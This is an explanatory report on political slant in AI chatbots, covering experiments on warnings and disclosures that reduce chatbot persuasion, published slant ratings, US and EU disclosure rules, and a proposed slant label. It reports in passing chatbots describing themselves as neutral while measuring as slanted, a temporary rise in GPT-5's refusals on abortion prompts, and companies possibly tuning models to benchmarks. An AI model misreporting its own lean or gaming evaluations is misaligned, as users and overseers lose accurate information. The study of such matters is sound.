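Every participant also had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas outside an experiment people might close the chat as soon as they saw the card. An earlier experiment, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), gave 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons descriptions of political outreach rather than the outreach itself. In both countries, people found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable than informational outreach and trusted the organisation behind it less. The Britons were also less willing to take part in it. Intent disclosures could therefore reduce a campaign's total influence by more than half, because some people would never begin the conversation.

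### General warnings about AI persuasion

A general warning is less specific than an intent disclosure because it describes what AI systems can do, not the particular system someone is using. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. The warning stated that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may have motives beyond giving accurate information, and may emphasise one side of an issue. It also stated that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate".

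In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed denser housing with 1,992 people, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 talked with 1,216 people, each about one of 15 political questions on subjects such as the minimum wage, import limits and the death penalty. The models argued against the participant's initial view, or in a randomly chosen direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

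Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the models' influence by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 59%. Participants' trust in generative AI fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, a change that was not statistically significant.

The percentage is less certain than this interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effects in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the models' influence by 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average. The percentage method may overstate the effect because the second experiment had only about 27 people in each group for each question. If people without a warning move unusually far on one question by chance, the percentage reduction looks both larger and more precise, so that question gets extra weight in the average. But a quarter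 may be too low, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, so part of the 8.42 points may not have been persuasion. The warnings clearly reduced the models' influence, but "about half" is a rough figure.

In the second experiment, the warning also told some participants whether the model would argue for or against the position they discussed. This added detail made no detectable difference to the warning's effect. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50.

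That is surprising, because readers need to know a slant's direction to correct for it. But participants could easily tell which side the chatbot was on once it began to argue, so they may have learned nothing new from the extra sentence. Readers get no such hint from a default answer that leaves out four studies. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit from naming the direction, since the margin of error for each warning was more than three points.

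### Claims that a chatbot favours the other party

Politicians and commentators usually describe AI bias in partisan terms. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans that tested how such claims affect a chatbot's influence.

The researchers first looked for economic misconceptions among the participants, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that each job taken by an immigrant means one fewer for a citizen. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about a misconception they held. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant of the consensus view among academic economists, to be truthful and not to make up evidence.

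Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no information about bias. Another quarter read a mild notice that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral. The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities, while Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X. Half of this group also saw information about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had donated to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

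Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read a warning about the training data and by 0.86 among those whose warning also mentioned Altman. The warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

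The mild notice reduced persuasion by only about 2%, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 17%. This may be because readers found the notice reassuring. Its full text, given in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an earlier version of the study, described the training data as diverse and mentioned companies' efforts to reduce bias.

Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, but they weren't detectably more dismissive of it. This resembles the reaction to the intent disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but here people were arguing against the consensus among economists.

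### A warning that made no difference

People can take in a slanted argument without having a conversation with a chatbot. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) studied writing assistants that suggest the next words as someone types, in two experiments with a total of 2,582 people.

In the first experiment, participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these participants ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted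 none of the suggestions. Another group read a list of the same arguments before writing, which had a weaker effect.

The researchers tested warnings only in the second experiment, which had 1,097 participants. This time GPT-4 made slanted suggestions for essays on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they started writing and others right after they finished. Neither warning significantly reduced the shift in their attitudes. Because the participants were divided among several groups, the experiment may have missed a modest benefit, but it showed no sign of the large reductions found in conversations.

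Most people who received the slanted suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and didn't think the assistant had influenced them. The researchers modelled the warnings on those in real AI applications, according to a passage from the study quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. People may already ignore such notices.

The table compares the results by type of notice.

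| Notice | Study | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI-identity label on a written message | Gallegos and colleagues | No detectable change |
| AI-identity label on a chatbot | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No meaningful change |
| AI-identity label with an intent disclosure | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half |
| General warning that AI can be told to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Down by 46% |
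| The same warning with the direction of argument | Orchinik and Rand | No detectable further change |
| Mild notice that AI isn't perfectly neutral | DiGiuseppe and Robison | No detectable change |
| Claim that ChatGPT favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down by 23% to 28% |
| Warning about a biased writing assistant | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | No detectable change |

### Why the results differ

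A user who has been warned that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can use the conversation to object to its claims or ask for the other side's case. Tomaino found that people usually argue less with an AI than with another person, so a warning may partly restore their habit of arguing back.

Someone who writes with a biased assistant isn't arguing with anyone. They may accept a sentence to save time and then adjust their opinion to fit what they have written. They may also infer their opinion from their own essay, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall because they have just worked with them. Williams-Ceci mentioned all three explanations to Dolan and said the experiments can't distinguish between them. None of them requires trust in the assistant, so a warning that lowers trust might not help.

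Timing could also matter. Williams-Ceci suggested that warnings might work only if they appear beside the suggestions. But Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before the conversation and were still less persuaded, so a warning doesn't always have to stay on the screen to work.

Wording probably explains some of the remaining differences. The notices that reduced influence gave people a reason to see the system as an opponent. Orchinik and Rand mentioned manipulation and hidden motives, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed an instruction to change people's opinions, and DiGiuseppe and Robison linked ChatGPT to the other party. The mild notice said only that no system is perfect. Similarly, in a study of news articles, *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, a forewarning made readers more aware of biased reporting but had no general effect on their attitudes.

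This explanation relies on comparing experiments that also differed in their models, subjects and participants. No researcher has yet given all these notices to randomly chosen users of the same chatbot. Such an experiment could show whether people respond to the information in a notice or mostly to how threatening it sounds.

The partisan warnings reduced influence less than the other successful warnings did, although one might expect party loyalty to provoke the most resistance. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting factual beliefs, and people may find evidence about rent control harder to resist than a case for a policy they dislike. The partisan warnings also attributed the slant to training data and described it as possibly inadvertent, and people may resist accidental bias less than deliberate persuasion.

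### Correction or blanket discounting

A successful correction removes the slant and keeps the information. To tell whether a notice does this, researchers need to know how much of the chatbot's influence people should resist, and most of these experiments provide no standard for that.

Without a notice, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people by 12.6 points. Automated fact-checking rated 95.7% of its claims as accurate, so some of that movement may have been reasonable learning from good evidence. The rest may have come from hearing only one side. Halving the movement with a notice was not enough if three-quarters of it was undue, and discarded useful information if only a quarter was. We can't tell which is closer to the truth, because support for a policy has no correct value to compare against.

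Orchinik and Rand's results have the same limitation. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand see as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount everything in the one conversation that came with a warning. They themselves say researchers still need to find out how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

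DiGiuseppe and Robison do provide a standard, the consensus among economists, and by that standard their warnings made people less accurate. Participants who read that the chatbot favoured the other party kept more of the misconceptions it was trying to correct. The standard isn't perfect, because the researchers relied on the model to identify the consensus, and some of the statements mix facts with judgement. For example, one "correct" answer was that trade deficits "aren't automatically bad". But economists broadly agree that tax cuts don't usually pay for themselves, and a warning that leaves more people believing the opposite doesn't help them correct for slant.

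The same experiment also partly tests whether people took the direction of the supposed slant into account. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control. A reader who allows for the lean should find the argument more convincing, as with the *Denver Post*'s endorsement of Al Gore, while someone who discounts everything from a suspect source would find it less convincing.

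The result looks more like discounting, because the warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison separated participants by whether their misconception fitted their party's position. The division is rough, since they grouped Republicans who disliked trade deficits with those who supported rent control, although Trump has attacked trade deficits for years. The chatbot also argued for the consensus in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would help people resist a slanted argument.

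The notices in the other two studies had no detectable effect, so we can't use them to tell correction from discounting. The best available evidence suggests that at least some warnings lead people to discount good information. No experiment has shown that a warning helps chatbot users correct for a political slant while still accepting what is true.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

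The model from the tariff example shows what a better experiment would have to measure. Let m be a person's first guess, s the figure the chatbot reports, b the slant the person subtracts and w the weight they give the result. Their estimate then changes by

change = w × (s − m) − w × b

People who discount a chatbot give its answers less weight (a lower w), while people who correct for its slant have an estimate of that slant (b) close to the true value. If a chatbot inflates a figure and participants' initial estimates are below that figure, both reactions make them move less towards it, so researchers can't tell which occurred.

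Researchers can distinguish correcting from discounting if some participants' initial estimates are above the chatbot's figure. Suppose domestic buyers bear 64% of a tariff's cost and a slanted chatbot reports 70%. The table uses the same weights as before, 0.8 for people who trust or correct the figure and 0.44 for people who discount it.

| First guess | Trusts the chatbot | Subtracts the slant | Discounts the chatbot |
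|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 61.2% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 72% | 67.2% | 75.6% |

Correcting and discounting lead to similar answers for someone who starts at 50%. But for someone who starts at 80%, correcting moves the final estimate further from the first guess than trusting the chatbot would, while discounting keeps it closer.

An experiment could use this difference by asking political questions with established numerical answers that few people know. Participants would guess, discuss the question with a chatbot and then answer again, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers would randomly assign each person a chatbot that gave figures that were accurate, too high by a set amount or too low by a set amount. They would also randomly assign each person to receive no notice, a general warning or an accurate description of the slant's direction and usual size.

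They could then plot how much each person changed their guess against the gap between the chatbot's figure and the first guess. The line would be flatter if the notice made people give the chatbot's figure less weight, but would shift up or down with the same slope if it helped them correct for the slant. Players in Vidal-Perez and colleagues' gallery experiment showed the second pattern, but they had repeatedly seen the true prices, and chatbot users rarely get that kind of feedback.

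A complete test would also have to include omissions. The chatbot could cite only four of the ten tariff studies, all accurately, and the researchers could record whether participants asked for evidence on the other side. Participants' final estimates of what all ten studies found would show whether the notice had helped. A warned participant who rejected the four cited studies would be no better informed.

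Psychologists have run similar experiments on medical decisions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI assistant gave mostly good advice, but it systematically missed cases for some participants and raised false alarms for others. Because every sample had a right answer, the researchers could count how often people followed wrong advice.

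General warnings about errors and bias reduced this and made people less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone. In an experiment with 175 students, telling them how often the AI was wrong worked better than telling them how often it was right, although the information was equivalent. Even with warnings, people with AI help still made more mistakes than people without it. The task was much easier than politics, because participants could see the cells and check the advice.

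### Default slant has no intent to disclose

Nearly all the chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and the biased writing assistants had instructions to favour a side. The notices therefore describe instructed slant, which an operator could disclose by publishing the instructions.

A notice that a chatbot is intended to persuade would be false if the slant is just the model's default. A company could instead publish its model's measured lean, but users would then have to work out whether it applied to their question. The closest existing test is DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about an unintended political lean from slanted training data. But their chatbot was trying to persuade people, so the test doesn't show how such a notice would change the influence of an ordinary answer.

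A general warning might do more harm than good if the slant is small. In the tariff example, suppose a warning halves the weight people give a chatbot, from 0.8 to 0.4, and the slant could go either way. If the slant is typically 10 points, the warning reduces people's typical error from 9.2 points to 7.5. If it is typically 3 points, the warning raises the error from 5.1 to 6.4, because the useful information people discount outweighs the slant they avoid. The warning makes no difference to the error when the slant is about 6.5 points. That threshold depends on how much people knew beforehand and how noisy the answers are, but a warning that helps people who use a campaign's chatbot can hurt those who use a fairly balanced one.

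Testing whether a notice reduces the effect of default slant would also be difficult. If default slant shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, like the covert arguments in the eight-week experiment, and a notice halved that shift, researchers would need roughly 54,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Questions with known answers would be more practical, because researchers could compare how far people's estimates were from the truth instead of looking for small changes in political views.

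### Repeated warnings and false ones

These experiments tested each notice in a single session, usually right before one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that a notice's effect may weaken as users get used to seeing it. Even in their experiment, where people had to spend ten seconds on the card and saw a banner throughout the chat, a fifth didn't correctly recall the intent disclosure. Someone who sees the same sentence under every answer for a year will probably give it much less attention.

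A permanent notice also can't help users work out which answers need checking, because it appears below recipes and balanced summaries as well as one-sided political arguments. A notice that appeared only when an operator had told the chatbot to favour a side would be more informative and might lose its effect more slowly. But users might then assume that an answer without a notice was neutral, even though the chatbot's default slant wouldn't trigger one.

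Notices about a chatbot's purpose would depend on honest operators. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company or campaign can misreport that purpose, and users cannot check the notice against the chatbot's hidden instructions. A campaign could describe its chatbot as informational and keep the trust it would have lost through accurate disclosure.

False warnings can be as misleading as false reassurance. Suppose the chatbot in the tariff example accurately reports 64%, but a user has heard that it inflates such figures by six points. If the user starts at 50% and subtracts six points from the chatbot's figure, they end at 56.4% instead of 61.2%. A false warning misleads users more when they are better at applying corrections.

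DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows how easily people accept such claims. The researchers told Republicans and Democrats opposite stories about the same model, and both groups became more likely to think the model was biased against them. Everything the researchers said about Altman was true, but they told each party only the facts that would make it suspicious, so the warnings were themselves slanted. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that studies of the direction of AI bias were inconclusive.

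Most published tests place OpenAI's models left of centre, so the warning to Republicans was closer to the measured lean. The warning to Democrats claimed the opposite lean, yet it reduced persuasion by at least as much in the sample. The difference between the parties wasn't statistically significant. Politicians who dislike a chatbot's answers can therefore weaken their effect on supporters by saying that the chatbot favours the other side. Trump, for example, has often called AI "woke".

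## Published slant ratings and disclosure rules

A user who hears a politician say that a chatbot favours one party needs an independent way to check the claim. Newspaper readers can look at the editorial page. A published rating could do the same for chatbot users if it measured slant well, was updated for new versions and appeared where people read the answers. Several organisations had published ratings by late 2026, but each rating falls short on at least one of these points.

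### Who publishes ratings

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published political tests that they had designed and paid for themselves. Brookings criticises both companies for revealing too little about how they developed the tests, but the criticism applies more to OpenAI, which gave little detail about how it wrote its 500 prompts and no way to rerun the test. According to Harvey (2025, *Anthropic*), Anthropic released its data so that competitors could verify the results.

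Independent trackers also publish slant ratings. In May 2025, the Polarization Research Lab launched a public dashboard of the user ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had collected, partly to alert people to slant in the models they use. Repeating that work would require paying thousands of people to judge new answers.

The company Trakkr (2026) asked six models 61 political questions, 12 times each, with web search off, and had another model classify the answers. It published the questions, all 4,392 answers and the classifier's instructions, so anyone can look for mistakes.

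Trakkr's *Political bias in AI*, a web page for general readers, gives slant scores for six models on a scale where negative numbers mean left. In June 2026, ChatGPT scored −0.29, Gemini 0.00 and Grok +0.21. The headline result is that four of the six lean left of centre, but a table on the same page classes three of those four (Claude, Llama and DeepSeek) as "Center", with scores between −0.03 and −0.06. Someone who read only the headline might correct for leans too small to matter.

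Trakkr also asked the models which way they lean and compared the replies with the models' measured positions on economic questions. The replies from ChatGPT and Llama either described the model as neutral or avoided the question, but both models measured left of centre. Grok measured further right than its reply indicated, and Claude measured further left. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot's own description of its lean.

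Ratings also go out of date, and researchers can't find out afterward what a model would have answered last month. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for asking models the same questions continuously. Their project AI Watchman does this every week on hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, the project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. The rate returned to normal a week later, so a yearly test would probably have missed the change. Refusal rates don't measure slant, however, since a model can answer every question about abortion and slant all the answers.

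Many people are more likely to see a press report than a tracker. The *Washington Post* published the results of its own test in June 2026, in Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). Outsiders could check the test, as the LessWrong replication showed, but its results described the models only as they were when tested.

NewsGuard's ratings are the only ones here that appear next to a chatbot's answer. In May 2026, according to Novaknown, the company announced that its browser extension would show them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Users must install the extension and pay $4.95 a month. The ratings cover the reliability of the cited sources, not the slant of the answer, so a chatbot could cite only four of the ten tariff studies and all four could come from highly rated sites.

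| Rating | Who pays | Who can check it | How current it is | Where a user would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Published in 2025 | Company website |
| Anthropic's test | Anthropic | Anyone with some technical skill | Published in 2025 | Company website |
| User-rating dashboard | Academic researchers | Anyone who can fund a large survey | Launched in May 2025, with a second round that summer | Separate website |
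| Trakkr's index | Trakkr | Anyone, from the published answers | June 2026 | Separate website |
| AI Watchman | Academic researchers | Others can repeat the questions but can't recover old answers | Weekly | Research publications |
| *Washington Post* test | The newspaper | Anyone who repeats the questions | June 2026 | News article |
| NewsGuard's source ratings | Subscribers | NewsGuard decides the ratings | In chatbots since May 2026 | Beside the answer, for subscribers |

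### What the US government asks of its suppliers

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can meet the second principle by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

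This exception is the closest the order comes to requiring disclosure of slant. But it covers only judgments that a developer built in on purpose, and much default slant is probably unintended. It also applies only to models sold to the government, so it gives people who use ChatGPT at home no right to disclosure.

The White House budget office explained what vendors must supply in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for:

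- a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, the system or its data;
- tutorials, guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

Agencies may also ask for the results and methods of a vendor's bias tests, such as tests with paired prompts, but they don't have to. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias, which overstates the guidance's requirements. Vendors send these documents to the agency, and OMB doesn't require the agency to publish them.

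The minimum documents may contain nothing useful about slant. Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't include the word "bias". Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them. Agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable, and xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025.

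Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies to comply with the guidance. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force from that date. The guidance lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

State law had not filled the gap by August 2026. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review of state bills on AI and elections, which found proposals to address election misinformation from chatbots but no enacted laws. Even those proposals concerned false information rather than slant.

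### What European users have to be told

The European Union's AI Act applies to the public as well as to government buyers. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the text of its transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. They impose four duties:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
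- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people concerned.
- Organisations must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest.

None of these duties covers political slant. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that telling people they are dealing with an AI should help them decide how far to trust the content. But in the experiment that tested such a notice on a chatbot, the notice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the chatbot was. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but a heavily slanted chatbot complies if its users know it is an AI.

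Publishers don't have to label AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. When a newspaper publishes such text, readers can still use what they know about the newspaper to judge it. A private chatbot answer normally has no editor and doesn't count as published, so its reader has neither a label nor a newspaper's reputation to go on.

A second European law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), requires more useful information, but about advertisements. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to Mondaq's *Transparency of political advertising rules now in force*, the information publishers must show with a political advertisement includes the sponsor, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, any election or vote the advertisement relates to, and whether the sponsor used targeting. The European Commission adds that the advertisement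 must state its cost.

A sponsor's name often reveals the direction of slant, as a newspaper's owner can, but not its size. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they consider it a better model for chatbot disclosure than a label that says only "AI". They also argue that disclosures of a chatbot's purpose should be legally binding and open to audit. Such disclosures would help with a campaign's chatbot but not with default slant, which has no sponsor.

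| Rule | What it makes visible to a user | What that reveals about slant |
|---|---|---|
| US order and guidance | Guides and a reporting channel for federal users, and any deliberate ideological judgment that the vendor keeps under the exception | Possibly the direction of deliberate slant, but nothing about unintended slant |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | That a chatbot is an AI, or that AI generated certain published content | Nothing |
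| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Who paid for a political advertisement, its cost, the related election and any targeting | Often the direction, but not the size |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the public which way its chatbot leans or by how much.

### A label that users could apply

A usable label would state the direction and size of the slant on a particular topic, along with the reference point, model version, test date and margin of error. "Six points too high" has no meaning without a reference point, and users need the version and date to tell whether the label describes the model they are using.

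The date on a slant label matters because a company can change its model within a day. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the answer, and the next day he released a new version that named low fertility rates instead.

The example below is invented, including the chatbot and all the figures. It assumes a test in which the chatbot answers 40 factual questions about who bears the cost of different tariffs and 40 questions about whether governments should impose them, answering each question 20 times.

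| Item | Invented specimen |
|---|---|
| Topic | Tariffs |
| Model | ExampleChat 4.2, free app, with memory and web search off |
| Test date | 9–13 November 2026, valid until the company changes the model |
| Slant on facts | Overstates domestic buyers' share of the cost by 6 points on average |
| Margin of error for that average | ±1.3 points |
| Slant on single questions | Between 2 points too low and 14 too high on 95% of questions |
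| Reference point for facts | Middle estimate from a published review of studies |
| Slant on values | 30 of 100 answers favour lower tariffs, 10 favour higher tariffs and 60 favour neither |
| Margin of error for the gap of 20 | ±15 answers |
| Reference point for values | Equal treatment of both sides |

The label needs both the margin of error and the range for single questions. The margin of ±1.3 means that the testers know the average slant fairly precisely, but the wider range shows that the next answer a user gets may have almost no slant or more than twice the average.

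Someone who gets the familiar figure of 70% from this chatbot can subtract six points. With the same first guess of 50% and the same noise as before, their best estimate is 59.9%, compared with 66% if they assume the chatbot is neutral. The values entry gives them nothing to subtract, but it shows that an answer which takes a side is three times as likely to favour lower tariffs as higher ones, so they may need to look elsewhere for the case for higher tariffs.

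Few people would read ten rows before asking about tariffs, so the chat window could show one sentence, such as "On tariffs, this model's cost estimates usually run about 6 points too high", with a link to the rest. It is uncertain whether people would use it correctly. In Hinterreiter's study of news articles, showing an outlet's position on a left–right scale did not significantly affect readers' ability to spot biased words. A sentence about the user's topic is more specific, but nobody has yet shown that it helps chatbot users correct for slant.

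Such labels would also take a lot of testing. Metaxa and Engler found that researchers should repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. The invented test needs 1,600 answers for one model on one topic, so covering six models and 30 topics would take 288,000 answers for each update, about 66 times as many as Trakkr collected. Metaxa and Engler call cost the most immediate barrier to regular monitoring, and they want companies to give researchers cheaper access.

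Even with this many answers, the specimen's margin of ±1.3 covers chance and the choice of questions, but not different wordings of the same question. Faulborn et al. (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias were often unstable when the prompts changed. A real test should include several wordings of each question and widen the margin to account for the variation between them.

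### Who sets the zero point

Any label depends on a definition of neutrality, and no definition has wide support. Metaxa and Engler note that the companies have different goals. Anthropic aims for even-handedness, OpenAI for objectivity, and Meta for models that can explain both sides of a dispute. Each company could choose the standard that makes its model look best.

Trakkr places Gemini exactly at the centre, but the nearest politician on its map is Anthony Albanese, who leads Australia's centre-left Labor Party. A Danish user might not find Australian or American politics a useful reference point. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test that gave several chatbots statements from Danish election quizzes, which provides a Danish reference point.

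A label can address this by including its reference point and, where people disagree about which point to use, results for more than one. For example, it might show that a model is left of the average voter but close to the midpoint between the parties. This is more complicated than a single score but less misleading. Users can also compare models on the same test without agreeing on a zero point, because moving the zero point doesn't change the models' order.

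The bigger danger is a government that decides what counts as neutral for everyone. The White House order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear AI would tilt to the right. Hall objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration made its demand without explaining how to measure bias or avoid sliding into censorship. OMB's guidance mentions paired prompts as a possible test but sets no neutral point or passing score.

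A law can require slant to be measured without defining neutrality. The European advertising rules similarly make sponsors identify themselves without asking an official whether the advertisement is fair. A law on chatbots could require companies to give outside testers access and link to their results, and let the testers choose the reference points. Governments could still pressure companies informally, but they would find it harder to change several independent measurements than one official score.

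The testers would have political views too. Metaxa and Engler call Trump's order misguided and harmful, and they doubt that political neutrality in AI always benefits the public. Some conservatives would therefore distrust a rating from their project. But the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls for independent platforms to monitor political bias in AI. If groups with opposing politics tested the same models and got similar results, users on both sides would have good reason to believe those results.

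### Companies that train to the test

Once a score matters, companies have a reason to improve the score instead of the model. Hickok warns that they can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks while the problems remain in real use. Publishing every question, as Trakkr does, lets outsiders check the results but also lets companies train on the answers. If every question is kept secret, users have to trust the tester.

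Testers can combine the two by using new questions in each round and publishing them afterwards. They can then compare a model's results on old and new questions. Suppose the invented chatbot overstates tariff costs by one point on last year's published questions but by six points on equally difficult new ones. The gap suggests the company trained the model on the published questions without removing the slant. If the error falls to one point on both, the training has helped users, whatever the company's motive.

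AI companies could also audit each other. They have the money, the technical skill and a commercial reason to find faults, much as competing newspapers do. Anthropic published a test that included competitors' models, and two of them scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own, so companies don't always publish results that favor themselves. OpenAI, Google and xAI could each publish tests of the others, and users could look for findings that the companies agree on.

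Agreement between rivals would be weaker evidence if they all relied on AI graders with the same slant, so people from both parties should also rate a sample of the answers.

### Labels as party badges

Users might take a slant label to mean that a chatbot is on one political side. Trakkr's map encourages this reading because it lists Germany's Greens as the closest match for ChatGPT. Someone who dislikes the Greens may then reject an accurate answer about tariffs, just as participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment held on to misconceptions after reading that ChatGPT favoured the other party.

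Badges could also divide users between chatbots. The Manhattan Institute warns that if AI systems had different politics, people might seek out the ones that reinforce their beliefs. Chopra and colleagues' newsletter experiments support this concern, because voters turned away from slant against their own party but mostly not from slant in its favour.

A label can reduce the risk by describing positions on a topic instead of naming parties or politicians. Readers can adjust a figure labeled "overstates the cost to domestic buyers by 6 points," but they would mostly use "left-leaning" to pick a side. Describing positions won't help much on abortion, where the parties' positions are well known. Some users may also choose a more balanced model if they can see the difference. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, raters said they were more likely to use models that had been told to be neutral.

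### What a single score hides

A model that favours the left on welfare and the right on trade could have an average lean of zero, so users who saw only that score would find nothing to correct. Trakkr partly avoids this problem by giving separate results for areas such as civil liberties, foreign policy and the environment. It also reports how consistently each model holds its position and how far that position shifts under pressure. Grok scored 97% for shifting under pressure and Gemini 11%, so Grok's average is a less reliable guide to the answers a persistent user will get.

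The tariff model shows how much a topic label could add. Suppose the chatbot's slant on individual questions has a standard deviation of 8 points around its overall lean, but the standard deviation among questions about tariffs is only 4 points.

| What the reader knows | Typical error |
|---|---|
| That slant could go either way | 7.5 points |
| The model's overall lean | 6.9 points |
| The model's lean on tariffs | 5.4 points |
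| The exact slant of the answer | 4.5 points |

The topic label takes the reader about 70% of the way from knowing nothing about the slant's direction to knowing the exact slant, compared with about 20% for the overall lean. The topic label would help less if the model's answers varied more within each topic.

No label can cover every service that uses a model, because companies embed models in larger systems with their own filters and instructions, as Metaxa and Engler point out. A campaign website that runs on ExampleChat would need its own test, and its users would still need to know what the operator told the model to do.

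## A procedure for checking a political answer

No chatbot yet comes with a label telling users to take six points off its tariff figures, so anyone who cares about an answer has to check it. A careful user can do this in eight steps:

1. Write down an estimate before asking.
2. Separate the factual part of the question from the part about values.
3. Turn memory off.
4. Ask from both political sides and compare what each answer leaves out.
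5. Ask for the strongest case on the other side.
6. Open the cited sources and find out who runs them.
7. Ask a second system with a different measured lean.
8. Adjust the estimate.

Suppose the neighbour in the tariff example is deciding whether the government should keep the new tariff. The figures in his case are illustrative.

### Before asking

He first writes down that domestic buyers probably bear 50% of the cost, give or take 10 points. Without this note, he couldn't tell afterwards how far the chatbot had moved him. The note may also protect him from wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to commit to a judgment first. But the paper also cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with a sample of 373, in which three measures of this general kind didn't reduce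 bias from AI recommendations.

Writing an estimate first can also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at cases where 27 people had answered differently from an AI. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers allowed for which answer was right. The neighbour therefore also writes down his margin of 10 points, to remind himself how unsure he was.

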